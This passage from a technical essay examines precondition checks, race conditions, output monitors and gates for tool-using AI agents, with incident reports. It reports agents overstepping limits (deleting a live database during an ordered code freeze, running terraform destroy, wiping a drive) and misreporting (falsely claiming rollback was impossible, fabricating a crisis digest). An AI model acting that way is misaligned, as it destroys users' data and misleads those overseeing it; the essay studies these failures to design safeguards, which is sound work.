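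If the robot runs out of viewpoints, VAP-TAMP uses the latest majority answer. If that answer is "no", VAP-TAMP also changes its record of the scene, and the planner uses the changed record to make a new plan. A false block can therefore waste time and also produce a wrong plan, in which the robot may start looking for a cup that is in front of it.

In 100 service tasks with a real mobile robot, VAP-TAMP succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 76% for OK-Robot and 69% for COWP, which uses language models to handle unexpected situations. These are comparisons between whole systems, so they don't show how much of the difference came from checking preconditions. VAP-TAMP also checks whether each action worked, which should catch some violations that the precondition check misses.

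The right response to an uncertain predicate depends on how bad each mistake would be, as it does when a probe returns no result. *EMPIRIC* (2026) effectively uses a threshold of one half for its checks after each action, treating an expected result as absent when it is more likely false than true. A threshold of one half makes sense for deciding whether to act only if both mistakes are equally bad. If spilling the milk is nine times as bad as an unnecessary second look, the robot should be at least 90% sure that it is pouring into a container. A trustworthy probability is hard to get because, as Oloo and colleagues note, vision-language models don't provide calibrated confidence.

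Some systems avoid the estimate by assuming that actions work. *EvoPlan* (2026) tests an action's preconditions and checks the proposed route for safety before a mobile robot moves. If the route is blocked or passes too close to a person, it reports this to the planner, which can choose another action. After a move, however, it records the expected effects without checking that they occurred. An undetected failure can therefore make the next precondition appear true, as could happen with the internal model in STRIPS.

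### Watching an action while it runs

A shell command usually finishes in a moment, but a robot can take several seconds to reach for a bottle, and someone may remove the bottle in the meantime. *ConditionNET* (2025) therefore repeats the precondition check during the movement. Its classifier takes a camera image and the name of an action, and labels the scene as satisfying the action's precondition, showing the action's effect, or neither. If someone removes the bottle, the robot can stop and do something else instead of completing the grasp.

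Vision-language-action models are harder to check because they turn images and an instruction directly into movement. A gate has no call such as `pick(cup)` to intercept, and nobody has listed preconditions for each small motion. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, 2026) instead monitors the internal activations of one such model, $\pi_{0.5}$, for signs that the task is going wrong. In simulated and physical tests, this method detected failures at least as well as monitors that used a separate vision-language model, without the extra computation of running one.

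This result complicates the argument for placing the check outside the model, since the model's internal state evidently contains useful evidence of its own failures. But the monitor still makes the decision instead of the model, and it may miss the same errors the model misses. If a reflection causes the model to misclassify a closed glass door as open, the model's activations may look normal until the robot hits the door. A separate sensor could detect the door beforehand.

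## Stale checks and wrong results: what a precondition check misses

Files and database records can change between a precondition check and the action that depends on it. For example, a gate may confirm that `archive` is a directory, but if another program deletes the directory before `mv a.txt archive` runs, the command renames `a.txt` to `archive` instead of moving it into the directory. Even an up-to-date check doesn't help if the tool then returns a plausible but wrong result, because the agent will base its next call on a false assumption.

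### Changes between the check and the action

In computer security, this kind of race is usually called "time-of-check to time-of-use". Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, apply the term to agents that read something in one call and assume in a later call that it hasn't changed. In an example from Barke and Murali, an agent checks a user's calendar early in a conversation and books a meeting much later. They would treat every observation as evidence that can expire, and would have the agent check the calendar again before booking.

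A fresh check shortens the gap between checking and acting. If other people change a record at random times, once an hour on average, the chance of a change within $t$ hours is $1-e^{-t}$, which is 39% for half an hour but only 0.05% for 1.7 seconds. That may be good enough for a calendar, but it is less reassuring for a record that changes often, or if an attacker can choose when to make the change.

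To close the gap completely, the check and the action have to form one atomic operation, so that nothing can change the relevant state in between. In a database, the condition can go into the write itself:

```
UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE id = 4821 AND status = 'pending';
```

If the order has shipped in the meantime, the database finds no matching row and changes nothing. The trailing slash in `mv a.txt archive/` works similarly.

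Another remedy is to compare version numbers. The database increases a row's version number with every change, and the write includes a condition such as `version = 17`, where 17 is the version at the time of the read. This works even if nobody has listed the facts that matter, but harmless changes also block the write.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares these remedies on sixteen operations, such as restarting a job or granting a role. In one, an agent has read that a data snapshot passed validation and is about to promote it. The table shows how three checks respond to a change just before the write.

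| Change before the write | Block after any change in the system | Block if the snapshot's version changed | Block if a condition is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot now fails validation | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| An audit field of the snapshot changes | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| A monitoring note changes elsewhere | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |

The researchers then ran all sixteen operations on the PostgreSQL database while a second program made its change at the worst possible moment.

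| Check | Unsafe writes, all trials | Blocks after a harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Fresh read, then a separate write | 45.5% | 0% |
| Any change in the system | 0% | 100% |
| Version number | 0% | 80% |
| Conditions inside the write | 0% | 0% |

The fresh read was no better than no check because the second program always acted between the read and the write. When changes came at random times, writes after a fresh read were unsafe in at most 0.2% of attempts. In one busy setting, unchecked writes were unsafe in 66.0% of attempts.

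The perfect result in the last row partly reflects the test design, since the conditions in the writes covered every danger in the main test. Zheng and colleagues also tried five dangers outside those conditions, and the check missed all five. The version number caught three of them because they changed the row that the agent had read. A version check is a useful fallback when the list of conditions may be incomplete.

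The other two dangers came from changes in other tables. In one, a job starts using a file that the agent is about to delete. Adding the condition "nothing refers to this file" to the write helped only if the job had already recorded its reference. To prevent the error in every case, the job and the agent both had to lock the file's row before doing anything else.

The source of the version number also matters. When the model supplied it, 4.9% of all decisions led to an unsafe write. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number from the one in its prompt. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the row's new version, so an outdated write went through. When the scaffold kept the number from the original read, no unsafe writes occurred.

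Races can occur between agents even if no two of them write to the same object. In a case from *CoAgent* (2026), one agent repairs a service that runs a faulty software image, while another sets up a small trial copy that should match the service. The second agent reads the faulty image before the repair and uses it for the copy. Both agents do their tasks as instructed, but the copy no longer matches the service.

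To catch outdated information, a check has to cover what the agent has read as well as what it writes. The system in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) gives every file a version number and compares everything the agent has read with the current workspace before each write. If anything is out of date, the system rejects the write and returns the file's current content, the changes since the agent last read it, and a list of other outdated files. It then briefly reserves the file for the rejected agent so that two agents can't keep invalidating each other's work.

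Only some agent frameworks protect stored state from conflicting edits. AutoGen, a framework for multi-agent systems, uses version tags for stored state, according to *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026). Letta lets agents share a block of memory, but its documentation warns that simultaneous edits can be lost and advises having each agent write in its own section.

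### Three countermeasures on 66 tasks

Lilienthal and Hong tested ways to reduce such races on 66 tasks from AgentDojo, all with at least two tool calls. They labelled 56 of the tasks by hand as containing a possible race. This doesn't show how often races would happen in practice, because it only means that a later call depends on something an earlier call read. Their three countermeasures were:

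- **Rewriting the prompt.** A model rewrites the user's request so that it leads to fewer separate checks. For example, a request to see whether a file exists and then open it becomes a request to open the file only if it exists at that moment. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring the calls.** GPT-4o marks pairs of tools in which the first reads something and the second changes it. Ordinary code then watches for those pairs and stops the second call. The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions, but only 14% of those in the agent's own plans.
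- **Fusing the tools.** When the monitor finds a risky pair, the scaffold replaces it with a single tool that runs both calls in succession. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average time between the calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three in place, the share of executed trajectories with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is from about eight to about five, which could easily be chance. The 12% is also hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66. It may count only the vulnerabilities that the monitor detected, since 14% of 55 is about eight. In that case, both figures omit most of the vulnerable trajectories.

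Fusing two calls also doesn't make them atomic like a conditional write, because something can still change during the remaining 0.07 seconds. A new read helps only if code compares it with what the agent assumed. In one of Lilienthal and Hong's examples, the fused tool lists the Slack channels again and then sends a message the model had already written.

### When a tool returns a wrong result

In *Tools Fail* (2024), Sun, Min and colleagues were among the first to study wrong tool results that arrive without an error message. They gave five models arithmetic problems along with the output of a broken calculator, which might return 21, 205 or −25 when the answer was 25. The models often copied the wrong number and made up a justification for it, even for problems they could solve without a calculator. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, it answered 46% of the problems correctly, and a warning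 that the tool could be wrong raised this to 81%.

As with the SAT formulas, the prompt contains everything needed to check the answer, but prompts rarely contain enough to check a stock price or a delivery date. Wrong results can also carry over from one tool to the next. In a simulated household robot, the object detector mistook a tomato for an apple and passed the error on to the program that planned the robot's actions.

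For a call that changes something, the scaffold can check a postcondition by looking at the environment afterwards. This is especially useful when a call times out. A payment, for example, may have gone through even though the confirmation never arrived, and an agent that retries would then pay twice. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) wrap each tool in code that checks for the intended effect before any retry. The code doesn't retry if it finds the effect, and it waits and checks again if the result is inconclusive. Each attempt carries an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the server recognise a repeated request and apply it only once.

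Mansoor and colleagues tested this with Gemini Flash-Lite on two simulated office tasks, with 25 runs per setting. At the highest fault rate, the share of runs with a duplicated action fell from 72% to 20% on a customer-activation task and from 76% to 20% on an invoice task. Success on the customer-activation task rose from 64% to 100%. That task requires exactly one welcome message, so the remaining duplicates presumably affected other steps.

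A postcondition can be too weak in the same way as a precondition. A check that only tests whether an invoice exists will pass even when the amount is missing. The check can also read stale data, because some systems take a while to show a new record to every reader. It may then miss a payment that went through, and the agent might pay again if the server doesn't support idempotency keys.

### Outcome Monitors

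When a call only reads data, there may be nothing to compare the result with. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, test whether the result resembles the tool's earlier, correct results. Their program goes through recordings of runs without faults and looks for properties that held every time:

| Property | Example | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A field repeats part of the request | The flight number is the one in the call | 2 calls |
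| A number is positive | The price is above zero | 3 values |
| A field has only a few possible values | The currency is one already seen | 4 values, at most 8 of them different |
| Two numbers have a linear relation | The total is the price plus a fixed fee | 4 pairs, with at least 3 different values |
| Two dates come in a fixed order | The start is not after the end | 2 pairs |

It also records which fields each tool returns and their types. Learning these properties from 400 runs took under two seconds and required no model calls. But with so few samples, some properties will be coincidences. One learned rule links a shopping cart's subtotal to the number of items in it, which can't hold in general if items have different prices.

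If a new result breaks a property, the monitor leaves the result in place and appends a notice. The notice names the broken property, usually with the field and the expected and observed values, and lists tools that could help the agent recover. In one case, a weather tool returned a temperature as text instead of a whole number. The notice listed that tool, so the agent could try it again, and a second weather service. The agent can ignore the notice and still use any tool.

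The main test used ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool-using tasks in which some tools fail. Panthi and Abdelfattah chose 80 difficult tasks whose faults produce no error message. Four models from DeepSeek and Qwen attempted each task with and without the monitor. The properties for each task came only from recordings of other tasks. They also tested a fifth model and used two other benchmarks, AppWorld and τ-bench (an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench).

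| Test | Completed without notices | Completed with notices |
|---|---|---|
| ToolMaze, four models | 35 of 320 (10.9%) | 90 of 320 (28.1%) |
| ToolMaze, MiniMax M3 | 5 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| τ-bench retail, impossible order status | 6 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| τ-bench retail, amounts that don't add up | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| AppWorld | 25 of 32 | 25 of 32 |

The last three rows are for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The notices helped most when the fault usually prevented the agent from finishing. On AppWorld, the monitor detected the fault in every run, but 23 of the 32 tasks succeeded with or without a notice, so the notices could make little difference.

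More reasoning didn't make up for the lack of notices. The ToolMaze prompt already included an instruction to check whether results made sense. Without notices, the two DeepSeek models completed 27 of 160 tasks, whether or not they had 8,192 tokens for thinking. With both thinking and notices, they completed 55. In a separate comparison, having a second model review each call before it ran raised completion by 3.75 points, compared with 15 for the notices. Reviewing calls may have helped less because the calls were often fine and the results were wrong.

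### What made the notices work

The list of recovery tools seems to have been the useful part. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested this by attaching a general warning to every result, with or without the list, on 57 tasks with two models. The agents completed 29 of 114 runs with no warning, 30 with the warning alone and 43 with the warning and the list. In another test, a general warning worked about as well as naming the broken property when the list was included, though that test might not have detected a difference of less than about 18 points.

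So part of the gain may have come from telling the agent which tools could replace one another. The agents could always use those tools, but the tool descriptions didn't say they were substitutes. Adding this to the descriptions might achieve some of the same gain without a monitor, but none of the controls tested that. With the monitor, there were 80 to 91 warnings per model instead of about 600.

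The researchers inserted all of these faults themselves, and they designed the τ-bench and AppWorld faults so that the monitor could detect them. These tests therefore show whether a notice helps once the monitor has found a fault, but not how often faults occur or how many the monitor would find in ordinary use.

A fairer test of detection used eight fault types based on a published list of production failures, written by someone who hadn't seen the properties that the monitor checks. Detection fell to about 46%, from 79.6% in an earlier audit on ToolMaze's own faults. The monitor caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values such as numbers and categories, but only 6 of 27 in plausible-looking text. It never caught text that had been cut short.

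The notices had no net effect on completion in this test, since about two thirds of the runs succeeded without them. But in about a fifth of the traceable runs without notices, a corrupted value reached a later call or the final answer, and nearly two thirds of the runs where this happened still passed.

### Blocking or advising

Weng and colleagues distinguish three levels of assurance for a rule. An instruction in the prompt is the weakest, a check in code is stronger, and removing the capability, for instance by never offering the model a certain tool, is the strongest. An advisory notice falls between an instruction and a check, because code detects the problem but the model decides what to do about it.

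A gate guarantees that no call runs while its condition is false, provided that every call passes through the gate and that the check and the action happen as one atomic step. An advisory check only guarantees that the model receives a warning. In the airline tests, a few forbidden changes went through after a warning, but none got past the gate.

When the detector is wrong, a gate can make the task impossible by blocking a valid call, while a notice leaves every option open but can still mislead the agent. The monitor issued a false notice in 14 of 114 pairs of ToolMaze runs without faults. Agents completed 74 runs with the monitor and 74 without it; five tasks succeeded only with the monitor and five only without it. The sample is small enough that the monitor could still lower the completion rate by up to about five percentage points.

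That loss could matter if faults are rare. In the least favourable case consistent with their data, Panthi and Abdelfattah's notices add 11.25 points when there is a fault and cost 5.26 points when there isn't. If a share $\pi$ of tasks has a fault, the notices then help only when

$$11.25\,\pi > 5.26\,(1-\pi),$$

or when faults affect more than about 32% of tasks. With their central estimates, the notices never do net harm.

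A similar calculation shows when blocking is better than advising. Suppose a share $q$ of a detector's alarms are right. The agent heeds a share $h$ of the right alarms and a share $w$ of the wrong ones. As before, let $L$ be the loss if a bad call runs and $B$ the loss from stopping a good one. Blocking is better when

$$q(1-h)L > (1-q)(1-w)B.$$

In Reddy and colleagues' audit, the cancellation gate was never wrong, so blocking was better than warning if the agent would have ignored even one warning. The baggage gate was right in only 2 of 42 cases. If an agent heeded 90% of its right warnings and 30% of its wrong ones, a bad call would have to do 140 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked one for blocking to be better than warning. But if the agent heeded both kinds equally often, it would always be better to either block every flagged call or remove the detector than to warn.

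Enforcing a check on a result can also cause errors. In the file-listing example from Liu and colleagues, a listing passes only if it matches ToolGate's record of the directory. If another program had just added a file, ToolGate would discard the correct listing and keep the outdated record. An advisory notice would at least leave the new listing in the prompt.

When a gate blocks a call, the message it returns may stop the agent from repeating the call. Zheng and colleagues compared four such messages in cases where every retry would have been unsafe. Agents retried 48.2% of the time when the message reported only that the version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy of the record. When it included the current record instead, the rate fell to 26.6%, and most of the remaining retries came from one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, which retried 86.7% of the time. The gate would still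 have blocked those retries. Also explaining that a precondition had failed lowered the overall rate to 5.2%, and naming the failed condition lowered it to 1.6%.

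## Reports from deployed agents

Researchers inserted most of the faults in the experiments on stale checks and wrong results. Reports from people who use agents in their own work show that similar mistakes also happen in ordinary use, and describe the damage they do. One of the best-known cases closely resembles the `mv` example. In July 2025, Google's Gemini CLI tried to move a user's files into a folder that apparently didn't exist.

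### The Gemini CLI file loss

The user, Anuraag Gupta, was a product manager trying out coding agents on Windows. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse* describes his post about the incident as deleted, but readers quoted much of it in a discussion on the forum Hacker News, which frontpage reproduces. The quotations and a retelling in the AI Incident Database's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) give this sequence:

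1. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the files there into `anuraag_xyz project`.
2. The agent found that it couldn't rename its own working folder. It decided to create the new folder and move the files.
3. It ran `mkdir` to create `anuraag_xyz project` next to the current folder. The command apparently failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked.
4. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The files disappeared from the original folder but the subfolders stayed, so the agent tried to move those separately.
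5. Gupta couldn't find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the changes. The agent searched for the files, found nothing and apologised.

In the apology, the model guessed that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently". The guess isn't evidence of the cause, because the model made it after an unsuccessful search and had learned nothing new about what `mkdir` had done.

Gupta's own explanation matches the `mv` example: without a destination folder, `move` gave every file the same name in turn, so only the last survived. But Gupta also wrote that he knew almost nothing about Windows commands and had used AI to analyse the incident. Several readers couldn't find this behaviour in the Microsoft documentation he linked to, and two of them described what `move *` does quite differently:

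| What `move *` does if the destination is missing | Who claims this | What would have happened to the files |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every file the same name | Gupta | All but the last are lost |
| Stops with an error | One reader | They stay in place, so something else removed them |
| Creates the folder and moves the files into it | Another reader | They are all in the new folder, and the agent looked in the wrong place |

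A third reader noticed that the recorded output didn't list the one surviving file that Gupta's explanation predicts. Some of the disagreement may come from Windows having two command shells, PowerShell and the older Command Prompt, in which `move` is a different command. *Incident 1178* in the AI Incident Database links to what it calls a purported record of the PowerShell session.

Under all three explanations, a gate would have stopped the loss if it had tested, before the first `move`, whether `..\anuraag_xyz project` was a directory. In the AI Incident Database's retelling, the agent's error was instead failing to confirm that `mkdir` had worked. Confirming this is the same test run one command earlier, as a postcondition of `mkdir` rather than a precondition of `move`.

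The agent reported that it could only access files inside its project folder, and the destination was outside it. A probe with the same restriction would have returned no answer, so the gate would have had to fail closed. If `mkdir` did work after all, the check would have passed, and the files were lost in some other way.

The damage was small because Gupta had set up a separate folder for his experiments. A copy in a version-control system such as Git would have let him restore the files whatever had caused the damage.

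### A state file that listed the wrong servers

In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost the live database of DataTalks.Club, his site for data courses, while Claude Code was helping him with a server migration. He was using Terraform, which creates and removes cloud resources and lists the ones it manages in a state file. The command `terraform destroy` removes every resource on that list.

Fortune (2026) traced the problem to a mistake in setting up a new laptop. The laptop was missing the Terraform state file, according to *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Rootly's interview with Grigorev. Readers in the Hacker News thread *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026) pointed out that he had also let Claude Code run Terraform's `plan` and `apply` without reviewing the plan himself.

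In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev reports that during a clean-up, Claude Code unpacked an archive of his Terraform files, which replaced the current state file with an older one that covered the live site. Claude Code then ran `terraform destroy`. Grigorev thought it was removing only the resources they had just created, but it deleted the live infrastructure, including the database, network and load balancers.

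It also deleted the database snapshots that Grigorev had counted on as backups. Tom's Hardware reported that Amazon's support staff helped him restore the two and a half years of data within about a day.

An approval prompt might not have helped, because Grigorev shared the agent's false assumption about the state file. He was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission requests, but he knew about the `destroy` command and chose not to stop it because it seemed logical to him that Terraform should remove what it had created.

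A precondition check could have helped if it had tested whether the state file listed only resources created during this task. Ordinary code could compare the file with a list of those resources. But somebody would have had to think of that test in advance, and more obvious tests, such as whether the state file existed and was valid, would have passed. A version check might have been easier to foresee, since the agent replaced the state file partway through the work.

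The most important missing safeguard was probably a permission limit. Deletion protection on the live database would have blocked the command however the agent came to run it. Grigorev has since added this protection and regular tests of restoring the database. A backup that Terraform couldn't delete would have made recovery easier, but the site would still have gone down.

### A freeze that existed only as an instruction

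The Replit agent involved in a July 2025 incident also seems to have had no permission limit. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database, then apologized* that the agent, from a platform for building software, had deleted a live database during a code freeze, even though Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, had told it not to touch anything.

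"No freeze is in force" is a policy precondition, and a gate could test it if the freeze were recorded outside the conversation. It would be simpler to give the agent access only to a development copy of the database. Then a mistake about the freeze, or about which database the agent was using, couldn't affect the live data.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that every version of the database was gone. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that he could still restore. A read-only check of the available backups could have corrected the agent's claim. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly argues from this case and Gupta's that agents can fail at recovery as well as at the original task.

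### A deletion that a gate would probably have allowed

In the next case, the agent seems to have been right about its environment. A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, posted a report called *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*. The agent had moved a project folder to another drive, as the user asked, and then decided to delete the old folder, which was now empty. Because of a mistake with nested quotation marks, Windows received the command `rmdir /s /q C:\` and began deleting the whole drive. The user lost about 200 GB and had to reinstall Windows.

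The old folder existed and was empty, and its former contents were safe on the other drive. A precondition check that took the folder's path from the agent's call would have confirmed all of this and allowed the deletion. But because of how Windows interpreted the quotation marks, the actual target was `C:\`. Only a check that reproduced that interpretation exactly would have detected this.

A permission limit would have been the better safeguard, for instance a user account that can delete files only inside the project folder. The check built into `rmdir` could also have helped. Without the `/s` option, `rmdir` deletes only empty folders, so even the garbled command would have failed without deleting anything. The agent was relying on the folder being empty, but it added `/s`, which disabled the check for that.

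Even this first-hand report appears to contain an error. The user wrote that free space on the drive fell from about 400 to 200 GB, but deleting files should have increased it.

### What single incidents can and can't establish

A well-documented case can show that a type of failure occurs and how much harm it can do. Grigorev's account shows that replacing a state file can lead an agent to delete a live system, and that recovery can take about a day even with the cloud provider's help. One such case is enough to justify deletion protection if the protection requires little money or effort.

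Case reports can't show how often such losses happen, because nobody knows how many sessions went well or how many losses went unreported. For example, ten public reports from a million sessions could mean that one session in 1,000 went wrong and 1% of the affected users posted about it, or that one in 100,000 went wrong and every affected user did. The first failure rate is 100 times the second.

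Comparisons between products have the same problem. After his loss, Gupta wrote that he was ready to pay for Claude because he wanted an AI that wouldn't delete his files. In the discussion at frontpage, several people replied that Claude had deleted theirs. One had asked it to remove a single function, and it deleted the whole file. Another, who had seen something similar the week before, took this as confirmation that such deletions weren't rare, but two stories don't establish a rate either.

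Incident databases can add errors. The AI-generated summary of Grigorev's case in OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes the data as lost and doesn't mention that he recovered it. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) combines Gupta's loss with an unrelated security flaw, so counting entries would treat two different problems as one. The number of reports per incident isn't a reliable guide either, since it mostly reflects press attention. The AI Incident Database lists five reports on the Replit case and one on Gupta's.

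### Eight weeks of silent failures in one system

People tend to post about dramatic losses. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives a fuller record of one system, including failures that nobody would have reported publicly. The system is a personal assistant that Wu built and runs on one Mac. It has about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing a daily digest, and sends him the results over WhatsApp and Discord.

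Wu wrote a full post-mortem for each of 22 incidents between April and June 2026. Every incident had reached the live system and gone unnoticed for a time while all automated checks passed. He sorted them into five classes by how the error had escaped notice.

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the environment | 1 | A monitoring script works on the development machine and dies on the Mac |
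| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A function looks for a file in three places, all wrong, and runs without it for five days |
| Lost error messages | 5 | A provider's free quota runs out, but the alert contains only "HTTP 502" |
| Fabrication | 4 | The assistant reports a crisis that never happened |
| Skipped steps and faulty diagnostics | 8 | A finished job never runs because nobody scheduled it |

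Many of these reports involve false preconditions, mostly in the ordinary software around the model rather than in its tool calls. For the job that nobody scheduled, there would have been no tool call for a gate to check.

The fabricated crisis began when a malformed character in a saved note cut a request short and the server returned an error. A logging function printed the error to the program's normal output, which another part of the program saved as if it were the content of the notes. A model looking for themes in this material found error messages and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". The assistant sent the analysis to Wu as a routine digest. The main fix was to send log messages to a separate output stream, so they couldn't end up in the model's prompt.

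In another case, the assistant saved a system alert in the chat history. When Wu asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with invented instructions for changing his Mac's security settings. In one of the four cases, a model call failed and a backup script sent leftover headings as if they were a weekly review. Its status file recorded that a model had written them. Wu describes all four cases as a model turning bad input into confident text, but in this one the script produced the message.

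Errors of this kind are hard to detect because the output looks normal. Wu estimates that a person reading the assistant's messages found about 70% of the silent failures, often because a digest seemed shallow or didn't arrive. The system's 4,286 unit tests caught almost none, partly because of how he chose the incidents, since a failure that a test caught in time would not have been silent. The 70% may also be high because Wu was unusually attentive and set aside half an hour a week to read the output as a user would.

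### Checks that couldn't fail

Some of Wu's incidents show how a precondition check can fail silently. In the longest, the assistant couldn't write its backups to an external drive for 60 days because macOS was denying access to scheduled jobs. macOS was also blocking several of the tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned empty output, which his software recorded as "normal". A gate could make the same mistake if its probe treated "permission denied" as "nothing there". Wu's tools now record a denial as a separate result.

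In another case, 67 checks had been running for months without testing anything. Their code was stored in a field that the program didn't read, so the program executed an empty string each time and recorded a pass. Wu found this only when he deliberately broke a condition to test a new check and the check still passed. If a check never blocks anything, the agent may always be meeting the precondition, or the check may not be working. Breaking each precondition on purpose is an easy way to find out which.

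Checks can also cause harm if they change what they inspect. One of Wu's audits was supposed to compare the list of scheduled jobs with the jobs actually set up, but it also tried to correct differences. A bug caused it to create duplicate entries three times. He now requires audits to be read-only, and a gate's probes should be read-only too.

### Preconditions written after a failure

Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether his audit checks could have prevented them, and whether the checks he added afterwards would stop them from happening again.

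| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Existing checks could have fully caught the problem | 0 of 15 |
| Existing checks gave a partial warning | 2 of 15 |
| Nobody had thought to check for this kind of problem | 12 of 15 |
| New checks would block at least half of the same class | 13 of 15 |

The sample of 15 includes only problems that reached the live system, so it leaves out any that a check caught earlier. This selection nearly guarantees the 0%, as it does the result for unit tests, and it means the sample can't show how many failures the checks prevented. The figure of 12 out of 15 is more informative because it shows why the checks missed these incidents.

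The figure of 13 out of 15 (87%) is based on Wu and Claude's judgment of whether the new checks would work, not on a measured rate of recurrence. Claude had helped build the system and write both the post-mortems and the paper, and no independent reviewer examined the incidents. Wu has published the post-mortems and the code, so others could test this judgment.

Even with these limits, the study suggests that a precondition written after a failure protects mainly against the same failure, and only if it is broad enough. Wu fixed a missing import in one script, and two days later an automated tool made the same mistake in eight others. He then turned lessons like this into checks that search all of the code. He has recorded no recurrence of any problem these checks cover, although the study lasted only eight weeks. The equivalent for Gupta's loss would be a rule for every operation that moves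 several files to one destination, because a rule for the `move` command alone would miss a Python script that does the same thing.

The assistant's longest failure to reply to its user, Wu, lasted 13 hours and began when the agent finished a task and saved its notes in `HEARTBEAT.md`. The system reserves that file, and when it isn't empty, the model receives an instruction to send a short acknowledgement if nothing needs attention. Another component removed those acknowledgements before they reached Wu, so he got no reply to any message. Checking the usual preconditions for creating a file would not have prevented this, because they would all have held. Wu's new rule prevents the model from writing to any file with a special meaning, including reserved files that haven't caused trouble yet.

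Developers can identify some preconditions before a failure occurs. Before anyone lost a file, a developer who read the documentation for a move command could have added a check that the destination folder exists. It would have been much harder to predict that an agent would unpack an old archive over a state file. Permission limits and separate backups are more useful against mistakes like that because they work even if nobody foresaw which assumption would be false.
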